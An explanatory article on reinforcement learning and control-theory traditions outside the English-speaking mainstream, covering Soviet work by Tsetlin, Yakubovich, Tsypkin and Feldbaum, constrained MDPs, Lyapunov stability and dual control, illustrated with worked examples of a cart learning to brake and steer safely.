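# Reinforcement learning traditions outside the English-speaking mainstream and their safety ideas

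## What is mainstream reinforcement learning, and what grew up beside it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from rewards and penalties. The system tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts, without being shown the right action. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore use the name for a class of problems rather than a set of techniques, so it can also include the work of people who approached the same problem with quite different techniques.

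Histories of reinforcement learning usually focus on North America and Britain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which a machine uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, in Massachusetts in the 1980s. Q-learning came from Britain. Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he submitted his Cambridge thesis on it in May 1989, after Barto had commented on a draft and become its external examiner. "Mainstream" here means the line of work that grew from these ideas and seeks the policy with the highest expected reward. Soviet, continental European, Japanese and Chinese researchers worked on the same problem, often in other journals and notation, and many of them considered a guarantee more important than a high reward.

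### The mainstream's tools

In a simple example, a cart carries parts from a storeroom to a loading dock. Its *state* is its position, its *actions* are the moves it can make from there, and its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Two routes lead to the dock. The ledge takes one step, but the cart has a one in ten chance of falling, which ends the trip. The corridor takes two steps and never fails. Reaching the dock earns a *reward* of 10. Everything else earns 0, including a fall, because the designer did not think of falls.

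A Markov decision process is the formal version of this story: states, actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The *value function* V(s) gives the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

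V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the state the best action leads to. A cart halfway down the corridor is one step from a certain reward of 10, so that state is worth 10. With γ = 0.8, the corridor is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the storeroom and the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy takes the ledge.

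That calculation used the probabilities. Q-learning does without them. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of what each action is worth in each state, and after every move shifts the estimate part of the way, by a fraction α, towards what just happened:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

With α at 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, one safe crossing of the ledge raises its Q to 5, a second raises it to 7.5, and a fall then cuts it to 3.75. Kaelbling and colleagues report that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. To meet the second condition, the cart must keep crossing the ledge forever, even though it sometimes falls. The theorem gives no guarantee about what happens to the cart while the estimates converge.

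The cart also can't simply stop experimenting. Suppose it falls from the ledge on its first crossing, and from then on takes whichever route has the better record. Once it has learned the corridor, it will never go near the ledge again. It will be safe, but it will have settled on the wrong route according to the reward it was built to pursue. This is the tension between *exploitation* (using what one knows) and *exploration* (finding out more), and a common remedy is to pick a random action now and then. Researchers measure the reward lost during learning as regret, compared with acting optimally from the first step, so regret includes harm only if the reward accounts for it.

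The mainstream's standard repair is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps harm in a separate account. Eitan Altman, at the French research institute INRIA, set out its theory in a 1999 book, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism in the field. The policy must maximise expected reward while a second quantity, the expected cost, stays under a limit d. Give each fall a cost of 1 and set d at 0.05. A policy that takes the ledge with probability q falls with probability 0.1q and earns 8 + q on average, so the best it can do is q = 0.5, for an average of 8.5. The optimal cart tosses a coin. (Altman's theory allows for this: an optimal policy exists that does not change over time, but it may have to randomise.)

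Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward for each fall can give the same answer. The ledge is then worth 9 − 0.1λ against the corridor's 8, and the two are equal when λ is 10. The cart always takes the ledge if λ is lower than that and never takes it if λ is higher. Many algorithms adjust λ as they learn, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is safely within the limit, so some violations happen before the correction. The limit also applies to an average, so a cart that obeys it can still fall once in twenty trips. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this from the stricter demand that a constraint hold at every step, which would rule out the ledge entirely.

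### The control engineer's version

Control engineers have mostly wanted something stricter. *Control in the Cold War* (Bissell, 2013) describes their subject as "forcing a physical quantity to behave in a prescribed manner". They call the physical system the *plant*, whether it is an aircraft, a paper mill or a cart. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) lists the two fields' vocabularies side by side, and most terms in one have an equivalent in the other.

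| Reinforcement learning | Control engineering |
|---|---|
| policy | controller |
| environment | plant |
| reward (higher is better) | cost (lower is better) |
| value function | cost-to-go |
| random transitions between states | a dynamics function plus a disturbance |
| exploration | excitation, or probing |
| model-free and model-based learning | direct and indirect adaptive control |

*Adaptive control* is the part of control theory closest to learning. The controller adjusts itself while it runs because some of the plant's parameters are unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish it by its assumption that the form of the equations is known and only their parameters need to be estimated. This strong assumption allows proofs that are impossible for a learner with no prior knowledge.

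The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the main tool for those proofs in 1892. A *Lyapunov function* U assigns every state an energy-like distance from a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves under its controller. If such a function exists, the target is stable. For example, if the cart is a distance x from the centre line of its corridor and the controller steers it back by kx at each step, the next distance is (1 − k)x. With U = x², the next value of U is (1 − k)²x², which is no larger than the last as long as k lies between 0 and 2. At k = 2.5 the cart overshoots, and its error grows by half each step until it hits the wall. The algebra covers every starting position, so nobody has to run the cart to check. Finding U is hard for any system more complicated than this one, and there is no general method for doing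 it.

The optimal controller is sometimes also stable. If the cart's cost at each step is x² for its error plus the square of its steering effort, with no discounting, the optimal k is about 0.62. The cost-to-go is about 1.62x², which falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. It is therefore a Lyapunov function, and Vernade and colleagues show that this holds in general for linear plants with quadratic costs. But heavy discounting can make the optimal controller unstable. If the cart's error doubles at each step without steering, and γ = 0.1, the optimal controller steers back by only 0.27x and the error grows by 73 per cent a step.

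The two fields rank these aims differently in large part because they developed in different settings. Reinforcement learning developed largely inside simulators, where a program that crashes can be restarted millions of times. Early adaptive control was developed for autopilots. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces its motivation to 1950s aircraft whose handling changed so much over their operating range that no fixed setting would work. Vernade and colleagues write that optimality is often a luxury on a real physical system, and that a contribution to control theory typically needs a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety. Reinforcement learning researchers judge one another's work mainly by scores on shared benchmarks.

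In an experiment from the same tutorial, Vernade and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm over about 200,000 steps to make a simulated robot run. They later halved the damping in all six of the robot's joints, and the trained policy's performance dropped drastically. Adding an adaptive controller underneath the policy restored the joints' original behaviour, and with it the robot's running. But to make this work on such an irregular system, they had to change the adaptation rule, and its guarantee, which depends on certain assumptions, no longer applied.

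In this report, a safety idea is a definition, guarantee or method meant to prevent harm during or after learning. A proof that a self-adjusting autopilot cannot diverge counts, even if its author spoke only of stability, but a proof that a learner finds the best route sooner does not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints, during learning, deployment or both. The definition used here covers the same periods but does not require maximisation, because that would exclude people who never sought a maximum.

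### Four traditions

The Soviet tradition is the oldest. The journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* ("Automation and Remote Control") began in 1936, and Fradkov and Polyak, in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, call it the first in the world devoted to automatic regulation. Work on learning surged with the enthusiasm for cybernetics under Khrushchev. Starting in 1960, Aleksandr Feldbaum published papers in Moscow on dual control, in which each action both steers the plant and gathers information about it. *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (Tsetlin, 1961), a four-page note in the Academy of Sciences' *Doklady*, is part of a line of work on very simple machines that learn only from reward and penalty. Vladimir Yakubovich founded a Laboratory of Theoretical Cybernetics at Leningrad State University in 1959. There, instead of minimising a quantity, he used goal inequalities,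 which require only that an error stay within a stated tolerance. His Leningrad symposia on adaptive systems grew from 41 talks in 1972 to 277 in 1976. According to a CIA report on Soviet artificial intelligence, progress on search, pattern recognition and learning compared favourably with American advances.

Continental Europe contributed two largely separate strands, one on control and a later one on risk. Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark, at Lund in Sweden, published their self-tuning regulator in 1973, which estimates the parameters of the system it controls as it runs and uses the estimates to recompute its own settings. Their paper appeared in *Automatica*, which the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) had launched as its flagship journal in 1969. The work on risk came from people who already thought in the mainstream's terms. Matthias Heger, in Bremen, proposed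 in 1994 that a learner should judge a policy by its worst case instead of its average. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, also in Germany, put a limit on the probability of failure in 2005. Altman's book on constrained processes also came from France, so the boundary of the mainstream is unclear here.

Exploitation-oriented learning, the Japanese tradition, started at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Kazuteru Miyazaki, Masayuki Yamamura and Shigenobu Kobayashi published its early theory in 1994, in Japanese, in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Later papers came out in English, several of them in the Tokyo-published *Journal of Advanced Computational Intelligence and Intelligent Informatics*. The method strongly reinforces whatever has just succeeded. It requires only a rational policy, one whose expected reward per action is greater than zero, so the cart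 may take either route.

Chinese work began in control theory, which had its own journal, *Acta Automatica Sinica*, from 1963. By 1991 Lei Guo and Han-Fu Chen, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, were solving a problem that adaptive control had faced since Feldbaum. A controller needs varied input signals, called excitation, to identify the system it controls, but those signals also disturb the system. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Guo and Chen with an "elegant framework" in which the excitation fades over time. Groups at Tsinghua and Peking universities have since worked on safe reinforcement learning for cars and robots.

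### How separate they were

Soviet and Western control researchers were less separate than geography suggests, at least formally. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) held its first congress in Moscow from 27 June to 7 July 1960, just after its presidency had passed from an American to a Soviet, Aleksandr Letov. *Message from Moscow* (1961) reports about 1,100 delegates and 285 papers, while Bissell gives around 1,500 participants, half of them Russian. Bissell adds that the two sides had only modest contact, but some of it lasted. Bernard Widrow, an American pioneer of learning machines, met Yakov Tsypkin there and was astounded that he knew all about Widrow's doctoral thesis. Recognition seems to have been slower in the other direction, since the American Automatic Control Council's own history says that many of the Russians were unknown in the West at the time.

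English speakers could read their main journal, Avtomatika i Telemekhanika. According to its *Aims and scope*, all its scientific articles have been published in English translation since 1956, and Tsetlin's *On the behavior of finite automata in random media* (1962) was among them. Two Americans later replied in a Soviet journal. In *Comments on Automata in Random Media*, Hellman and Cover (1970) pointed out that a question Tsetlin and his colleagues had raised was equivalent to the two-armed bandit, the standard Western problem of choosing which of two slot machines to play. Kaelbling and colleagues published a diagram of Tsetlin's automaton in 1996. Ideas also spread through emigration. Vladimir Vapnik took his statistical theory of learning from Moscow to Bell Laboratories around 1990. Petar Kokotović, whose sensitivity theory Soviet engineers had taken up in the 1960s, left Yugoslavia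 for Illinois and later co-wrote a standard text on nonlinear adaptive control.

Coverage in English was still patchy. Fradkov and Polyak note with surprise that the 1970 book on pattern recognition by Mark Aizerman and his Moscow colleagues was never translated into English. *Notes on Yakubovich's method of recursive objective inequalities* (2020) calls the method "little-known" even among control engineers, and most of the results it surveys appeared in Russian.

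A second division was between university departments. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to engineers at the American Control Conference in Boston as a direct approach to adaptive optimal control, using the engineers' own vocabulary. Nearly three decades later, Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) still wrote in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* that the reinforcement learning and control communities had the same objective but had had relatively little contact until recently. Two of the four researchers worked in Stockholm and Lund, so neither language nor the Iron Curtain explains the limited contact they describe.

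Exploitation-oriented learning, a Japanese approach, grew out of profit sharing, a scheme from American research of the 1980s. Chinese researchers now publish much of their work in English at the main machine-learning conferences. One example is Safe RLHF, a Peking University method presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. It trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit, which is a constrained Markov decision process.

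## How did Soviet researchers make a machine that stops adjusting once its goal is met?

In Moscow in the early 1960s, Mikhail Tsetlin studied simple learning machines, or automata, whose whole memory is a position on a line. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the two-action version in the *Learning Automata* section of their survey. The line has 2N positions, or states. The automaton takes one action in the left half and the other in the right half. A reward moves it one state away from the middle, unless it is already at the end. A penalty moves it one state towards the middle, or, if it is already next to the middle, into the other half, so that it switches actions. N is the depth of the memory. From the far end, the automaton switches only after a run with N more penalties than rewards.

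Suppose one action earns a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. In the long run the automaton must cross between any two neighbouring states equally often in each direction, and from this we can work out how it divides its time. With N = 1 it takes the better action 75 per cent of the time, with N = 3 about 97 per cent, and with N = 5 about 99.7 per cent. As N grows, this share approaches 100 per cent, but only if the better action earns a reward at least half the time. If the two rates are 40 and 20 per cent, penalties outnumber rewards for both actions and keep pushing the automaton back to the middle, so it takes the better action at most 75 per cent of the time, however large N is.

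A variant published in 1963 removes the condition by tossing a coin after each penalty. On tails the automaton moves inwards, and on heads it moves outwards, as it would after a reward. Reward rates of 40 and 20 per cent then act like 70 and 60, so a long memory works again. In 1970, Hellman and Cover offered an answer to Tsetlin's question of which design is best.

A longer memory keeps the automaton from overreacting to bad luck, but it also slows its reaction to real danger, which matters if penalties stand for harm. In the cart example from the previous section, each safe arrival earns a reward and each fall earns a penalty. The corridor never fails, so an automaton that switches to it stays there for good. But an automaton that starts on the ledge, in the state next to the middle, falls on average once before it switches if N = 1, 10 times if N = 2, and 91 times if N = 3.

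If both actions sometimes fail, the automaton never stops switching between them, though it may switch very rarely. Vladimir Yakubovich, in Leningrad, designed learning rules that eventually stop adjusting altogether.

### A goal as an endless list of inequalities

Yakubovich started from pattern recognition. *An overview of works of the scientific school created by V.A. Yakubovich* (Matveev, Fradkov and Shepeljavyi, 2023) explains his approach with photographs of men's and women's faces. A computer turns each photograph into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and looks for a flat boundary with the men on one side and the women on the other. In 1963 Yakubovich gave a procedure that finds such a boundary with probability one, provided that the boundary exists and the photographs are presented in a suitable random way.

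Yakubovich then treated each photograph as a condition on the boundary. His note *Recurrent finitely convergent algorithms for solving systems of inequalities* (1966), submitted in June 1965, describes the algorithm. If the current boundary puts a new photograph on the correct side, nothing changes. Otherwise, the algorithm adjusts the boundary's coefficients just enough for the boundary to pass through the new point. Yakubovich proved that under natural assumptions the boundary changes only a finite number of times and then classifies every photograph correctly, including those the machine has not yet seen.

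Counting corrections was an American idea as well as a Soviet one. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite both a 1962 American proof by Albert Novikoff and Yakubovich's 1963 paper for algorithms that learn a separating boundary in a finite number of steps. Yakubovich went further by allowing an infinite list of conditions, each of which could depend on what happened before. *Finitely convergent algorithms for the solution of countable systems of inequalities* (Yakubovich, 1969) used such lists to design adaptive controllers. This is called the method of recurrent goal inequalities, though translators also write "recursive" for "recurrent" and "aim" or "objective" for "goal".

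For an example from control, suppose that a cart rolls past its stopping mark by a distance that depends on its load. The controller brakes early to compensate, but it doesn't know how many metres each tonne adds. Its current guess is θ. With a load of φ tonnes it brakes θφ metres early. The distance it should have allowed, y, becomes known only when the cart has stopped. The goal is to stop within half a metre of the mark on every trip:

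|φ₁θ − y₁| ≤ 0.5, |φ₂θ − y₂| ≤ 0.5, |φ₃θ − y₃| ≤ 0.5, …

Each trip adds one inequality to an endless list. If the inequality holds, the controller leaves θ alone, even if the cart stopped 40 centimetres off target. If it fails, the controller changes θ to the value that would have made the error on that trip zero.

The same rule works with several unknowns, such as the effects of load, speed and slope. θ and φ are then lists of numbers, and φ·θ means multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. Many settings θ satisfy any one inequality. With two unknowns, they fill a strip between two parallel lines, and the algorithm's Russian name means "little strip". The correction is a *projection*, which moves θ by the shortest route to the middle of the strip. If the tolerance is zero, the algorithm becomes the Kaczmarz algorithm, a known method for solving linear equations, but any noise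 in the measurements then keeps θ moving for ever.

### Why the corrections run out

The proof assumes that some true setting θ* satisfies y = φ·θ* + v on every trip, where the noise v is never larger than d. It also assumes that the tolerance e is more than 2d, the signal φ has length at most F, and the first guess lies within a distance R of θ*.

Write δ for the error φ·θ − y. By the first assumption, φ·(θ − θ*) = δ + v. When |δ| is greater than e, the correction is

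θ_new = θ − δφ / |φ|²

Subtracting θ* from both sides and squaring gives the new distance from the truth:

|θ_new − θ*|² = |θ − θ*|² − (δ² + 2δv) / |φ|²

The noise can work against the correction, but only up to a point. Since |v| is at most d, the quantity δ² + 2δv is at least |δ|(|δ| − 2d). Corrections happen only when |δ| is more than e, so this is more than e(e − 2d). And since |φ| is at most F, every correction reduces the squared distance by more than e(e − 2d)/F². The squared distance starts at no more than R² and can't go below zero, so

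number of corrections ≤ R²F² / (e(e − 2d))

With R = 2, F = 1, e = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this is 4/0.15, or 26 whole corrections. As Matveev and colleagues point out, the squared distance is a Lyapunov function for the learning process rather than for the motion of the cart.

The maximum number of corrections depends heavily on the tolerance. Halving the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the limit from 26 to 320, and at 0.21, barely above twice the noise, the limit is 1,904. The number of unknowns doesn't appear in the formula, although R and F will usually be larger when there are more unknowns. The limit also provides a check on the assumptions, because a 27th correction at a tolerance of 0.5 would prove that at least one of them was false.

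Matveev and colleagues give a more general version in which the controller makes only a fraction of each correction. The tolerance then only has to exceed d instead of 2d. If the fraction is 1 − d/e, the limit becomes R²F²/(e − d)², which is 25 in the example.

The hardest assumption to check is the first one, that a single setting would satisfy every inequality. Matveev and colleagues link it to the task changing little over time. If the cart's brakes wear out, there may be no setting that works in both January and June, and the corrections may never end. The limit on the noise is also strict, since one extreme reading can violate it. In 1989 Sergei Gusev, a member of the same group, relaxed it with an algorithm that pools past data, so that only the average squared noise needs a limit. His algorithm also stops after finitely many corrections, but it guarantees only that the average squared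 error stays small, not that every error does.

### What the count leaves out

The limit of 26 applies to the number of failures that lead to corrections, not to when they happen. Suppose that each tonne really adds two metres and the controller's first guess is zero. If the cart carries 0.2 tonnes on each of its first thousand trips, it overshoots by 0.4 metres, give or take 0.1. This is within the tolerance, so the guess stays at zero. On trip 1,001 the cart carries a full tonne and rolls about two metres past the mark. One correction then brings the guess to within 0.1 of the truth, and the cart meets its goal on every later trip. This sequence is consistent with the theorem, although the overshoot on trip 1,001 could send the cart over the edge of the dock.

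Matveev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the number of corrections is not the same as the time until the last one and gives no estimate of how fast the algorithm converges. A long period without corrections doesn't prove that learning is over, because another may still come unless the controller has already used up all its corrections. The method also does nothing to settle this sooner, whereas a controller using Feldbaum's dual control might have deliberately applied a heavier load.

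The count also treats every failure alike, whether the cart misses by 51 centimetres or by two metres. The algebra behind it does limit each miss in the example to RF + d, or 2.1 metres, and large misses leave room for fewer corrections. A two-metre miss reduces the squared distance by at least 3.6 out of a possible 4, so at most two more corrections can follow. But these are limits on distance, and the harm depends on where the cart is. A two-metre miss does no damage on empty floor but could destroy the cart at the edge of a dock, and the proof assumes that the cart can always make the next trip.

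The method can include firmer limits, which Matveev and colleagues describe as *unconditional* inequalities. The settings must satisfy these at every step, even during learning. The algorithm corrects θ as before and then moves it to the nearest permitted point. If the engineer knows in advance that a tonne adds at least 1.5 metres, the rule θ ≥ 1.5 keeps the first full-tonne overshoot to about half a metre. This protection comes from the engineer's prior knowledge rather than from the controller's learning, and it works only if the limit is correct, because the true setting must satisfy it too.

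### Close to the best worst case

In the stopping example, one trip's error has no effect on the next trip. In most control problems it does. Suppose the cart's sideways error x changes from one step to the next as

xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + uₖ + fₖ

where u is the steering, a is an unknown constant, and f is a push from the uneven floor of at most 0.1 metres in either direction. A controller that knew a would choose u = −ax and cancel everything it could predict. The cart's error would then be just the latest push, so never more than 0.1 metres. No controller can guarantee less, because the push comes after the steering.

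In 1976 Yakubovich solved a much more general version of this problem. In Annaswamy and Fradkov's account, the plant's output depends on several past outputs, on past actions that take effect after a delay, and on disturbances. The disturbances come from a stable filter whose input can take any values within a known limit, so they need not be random. The goal is to minimize the largest possible output from some time N onwards. If the plant's parameters are known, the best controller computes a weighted sum of its recent measurements, with fixed weights. If they are unknown, Yakubovich's algorithm adjusts the weights and comes arbitrarily close to the same worst case, which he called *suboptimal* control.

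He achieved this by turning the problem into an endless list of goal inequalities. For the cart, the designer might require the error to stay within 0.12 metres. A controller that knew a would satisfy this with 0.02 metres to spare, and the proof needs some margin like this. With a smaller margin, the machine may need more corrections. With the shortened corrections described above, and the same R and F, asking for 0.101 metres instead of 0.12 makes the limit on corrections 400 times as large. The signal in these inequalities is the cart's own past error, so an engineer can't assume that it stays below some F and needs a separate proof that it does.

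The performance measure also leaves out everything before time N, so a controller can do badly while it is learning and still achieve a worst case close to the optimum afterwards.

Later members of the school extended the result. Bondarko (2006), in *Adaptive suboptimal systems with a variable dimension of the vector*, treated plants of unknown order, where the designer doesn't know how many past values affect the next one. His result covers minimum-phase plants, which are roughly those with no hidden instability when a controller holds their output steady.

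Matveev and colleagues, from Yakubovich's school, argue that his work on suboptimal control anticipated reinforcement learning. Their claim has some merit, since the controller improves its performance on an unknown plant from its own experience. But the method needs linear equations of a known form and an error that it can measure immediately. Q-learning needs neither, and it can handle a reward that arrives many steps after the action that led to it. It seems fairer to call the two methods different solutions to overlapping problems.

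### Tsypkin's average

Yakov Tsypkin, in Moscow, began from a similar kind of ignorance. In a passage from 1965 that Fradkov and Polyak quote, he observed that engineers often didn't know the equations of a plant or the statistics of its disturbances, and sometimes couldn't even find them by experiment. He proposed to minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = E[Q(x, θ)]

Here Q is the loss from setting θ in situation x, and E is the average over all situations, weighted by how often they occur. The learner doesn't know how often they occur, so it can't calculate J. But it can take each situation as it comes and move θ a little in the direction that would have reduced the loss there:

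θₙ = θₙ₋₁ − γₙ ∇Q(xₙ, θₙ₋₁)

This is *stochastic approximation*, which the American statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had introduced in 1951. Machine-learning researchers know this form of it as stochastic gradient descent. The step sizes γₙ must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. They can reach any setting from any starting point, but they shrink fast enough for the effect of the noise to die away. If J is convex (bowl-shaped) and doesn't grow too fast, the settings converge to the best ones. Tsypkin showed that many existing learning algorithms were special cases of this scheme, with different choices of Q.

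Yakubovich's learner makes a finite number of corrections and then stops, while Tsypkin's generally keeps adjusting by smaller and smaller amounts. The two can also arrive at different settings. Suppose the cart needs no early braking on the 99 trips out of 100 when the dock floor is dry, but needs 0.8 metres on the one trip when it is wet. The cart has no sensor for water, so it must use the same setting on every trip. The average squared error is lowest at 0.008 metres of early braking. With that setting, the cart stops almost perfectly when the floor is dry but overshoots by 0.79 metres when it is wet.

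A tolerance of half a metre prevents this, because any setting between 0.3 and 0.5 metres keeps the error within tolerance on both wet and dry trips. If Yakubovich's method starts from zero and makes one-fifth of each correction, the setting reaches 0.39 metres after three wet trips and never changes again. However, the cart then stops 39 centimetres short on every dry trip, and its average squared error is about 24 times the minimum. With full corrections, the setting would never settle. It would jump to 0.8 metres after a wet trip and back to zero after a dry one, because the tolerance is less than twice the 0.4-metre error that even the best setting leaves.

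The better setting depends on how bad the rare overshoot is. The two methods are more alike than this example suggests, because the designer chooses the loss Q. If Q is zero within half a metre and rises outside it, Tsypkin's method also settles between 0.3 and 0.5. Fradkov and Polyak describe Yakubovich's idea as close to gradient search, but with a goal made of inequalities and a special choice of step sizes.

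The proofs differ more deeply in their assumptions. Tsypkin's assumes that situations keep occurring with the same frequencies, but doesn't need a single setting that is good enough in all of them. Yakubovich's assumes that such a setting exists and that the noise stays within a limit, but allows any pattern of noise within that limit, even the most harmful one.

Mainstream reinforcement learning is on Tsypkin's side of this divide because it maximises an average. Annaswamy and Fradkov think this is partly why its safety is hard to prove. Averaging over disturbances means running many random trials, and they argue that this inevitably leaves the stability conditions incompletely verified or violated. That seems too strong in general, because the average can be calculated exactly for some plants, including the linear ones in the previous section. But it fairly describes a learner that has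 only samples to work from.

### Robots, signatures and online learning

Yakubovich applied his idea to robots in a 1968 paper, which began by defining a *reasonable* system. A system is reasonable for a class of tasks if, on every task in the class, it eventually reaches a point after which it always meets its goal. His "simplest robot" has a sensor, a way of moving and a changing environment, all described by equations. Its "brain" chooses actions and updates an internal setting called the tactic. In a reasonable robot, the tactic eventually stops changing.

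He proved that a suitable brain exists under four conditions. First, the robot meets its goal whenever certain linear inequalities hold. Second, there is an ideal control that satisfies those inequalities with room to spare. Third, the robot can work out the size of its error from its sensors after each step. Fourth, the ideal control is bounded and varies smoothly with what the robot senses. Matveev and colleagues call this the first theorem of mathematical robotics. Like the count of corrections, it guarantees that the failures will end but sets no time limit.

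Yakubovich's group proved similar theorems for robots they called the grasshopper, the hawk, the eye-hand and the cyclist. These robots were simplified mathematical models. The hawk, for example, could represent an aircraft in flight. Yakubovich presented the results at a world congress on automatic control in Paris in 1972.

Experiments with real wheeled robots followed in 1974 and continued with a more advanced machine in 1980. In *Notes on Yakubovich's method*, Gusev and Bondarko announced that a 1975 film of what they call the first Soviet self-learning robot would be shown at a 2020 congress. In the 1980s the group helped develop the control system for the robotic arm of Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, and Gusev co-wrote papers on teaching a humanoid robot to walk on rough ground. Matveev and colleagues write that the wheeled robots showed that the theory was effective, but they don't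 report how often the robots failed or how close the robots came to the theoretical limits. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the proofs.

Yakubovich worked with Boris Kozinets and R. M. Lantsman on telling similar handwriting apart for criminal investigations. They described each signature by the coordinates of characteristic points, and the computer learned a boundary between writers. *Vladimir Andreevich Yakubovich* (Fradkov, 2021) lists two papers on the subject from 1966, one of them in a collection from a Lithuanian institute of forensic science. Other recognition tasks in the 1960s included recognising aerial photographs and extracting signals from noise. Because a wrong answer doesn't affect the next example, these tasks tested the learning rule without the added difficulty of control.

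Interest in the method has revived a little in machine learning. Lipkovich and Mironov (2021), in *Application of "Stripe" algorithm for online machine learning*, used the strip algorithm on data that arrive one item at a time. They compared it with a model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which is Tsypkin's side of the old contrast, and concluded that the strip algorithm was suitable for online learning. Lipkovich (2022) presented *Yakubovich's method of recursive objective inequalities in machine learning* at an international workshop on adaptive and learning control. Both papers are about learning from data, not keeping a machine safe while it acts.

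Tsetlin's automaton has had a larger revival as a component. In *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, Granmo (2022) builds a classifier out of many small automata. Each one controls whether a rule includes a single *literal*, which is a yes-or-no feature of the data or its opposite. In his example, the automaton has four states, from "maximally forgotten" to "maximally memorized", and the rule includes the literal only if the automaton is in one of the upper two. The states form the same kind of line that Tsetlin used, with N = 2.

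## How should a controller act while it is still learning?

The braking controller in the previous section learned only from the loads it happened to encounter. Feldbaum wanted controllers that would also act to gain information. He introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), and in *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) he described it as combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the plant to the required state. Learning and steering tend to conflict, because good steering keeps the signals small, and small signals are hard to tell apart from noise.

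Fradkov and Polyak give one of Feldbaum's own examples. A controller chooses an action uᵢ and sees the result

yᵢ = (uᵢ + vᵢ − μ)²

where v is random noise with a known distribution and μ is an unknown constant. The controller gets N attempts, and the aim is to make the last result as small as possible on average. It is like tuning a radio with a meter that shows how far off the dial is, but not in which direction.

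In a version without noise, μ is 3 but the controller knows only that it lies between −5 and 5. A first action of 0 gives a reading of 9, so μ is either 3 or −3. If the next attempt is the last and both values are equally likely, the controller's best choice is 0 again, which scores another 9. A guess of 3 would score either 0 or 36, which is 18 on average. A first action of −5 is a worse guess than 0 but much better for finding μ. It gives a reading of 64, which puts μ at a distance of 8, so μ must be 3, the only value at that distance within the range.

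When readings are noisy, each one leaves two humps of probability instead of two points. If the noise follows a bell curve, ten readings can leave a mixture of up to 1,024 bell curves, and the best next action depends on all of them. Feldbaum could not write the optimal strategy explicitly.

### Beliefs as part of the state

In principle, dynamic programming, which is based on the Bellman equation, solves all such problems. If the controller is still learning, the state has to include its current beliefs as well as the state of the plant. Control theorists call this combination a *hyperstate*. The equation accounts for how each action changes both parts. The resulting controller disturbs the plant now if more precise beliefs are expected to improve later control by more than the disturbance worsens it, so it needs no separate reward for learning.

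*Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) applies this to one of the simplest possible plants:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + buₜ + eₜ₊₁

Here y could be the cart's distance from the centre line of its corridor, u the steering, and e a random push with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The unknown constant b is the strength of the cart's response to steering. It could even be negative, if someone has crossed the wires. The controller's belief about b is a bell curve with mean m and variance p, so the hyperstate is just three numbers. Let V be the smallest expected sum of squared errors from now on. Then

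Vₜ(y, m, p) = minᵤ E[ y′² + Vₜ₊₁(y′, m′, p′) ]

where the primes mark values one step later. In lecture slides on the problem, Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, rescales the three numbers to two and solves the equation on a grid of 128 by 128 points.

This approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. With three unknown parameters, describing the belief alone takes nine numbers (three means and six variances and covariances). A grid with 128 values for each would have 128⁹ points, about nine billion billion. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, reported that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem this way, and that the intense interest of the 1960s had ended in despair.

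The bandit problem is a rare exception, because playing one slot machine changes neither the other machines nor what the player knows about them. John Gittins and David Jones showed in 1974 that, when rewards are discounted, each machine therefore has an index that depends only on its own record, and the best policy is always to play the machine with the highest index (Åström and Kumar, 2014, *Control*). This method doesn't work for the cart, because every action moves it.

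### Acting as if the estimate were true

Most engineers avoid the problem through *certainty equivalence*: the controller estimates the unknown parameters and then acts as if the estimates were exactly right. Treating estimates as exact is optimal if the plant is linear, the noise is normally distributed, the cost is quadratic, and the parameters are known, so that only the plant's current state is uncertain. The economist Herbert Simon proved a special case in 1956. If the parameters are unknown, the proof of optimality no longer applies. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) says that the principle is then an assumption made for convenience.

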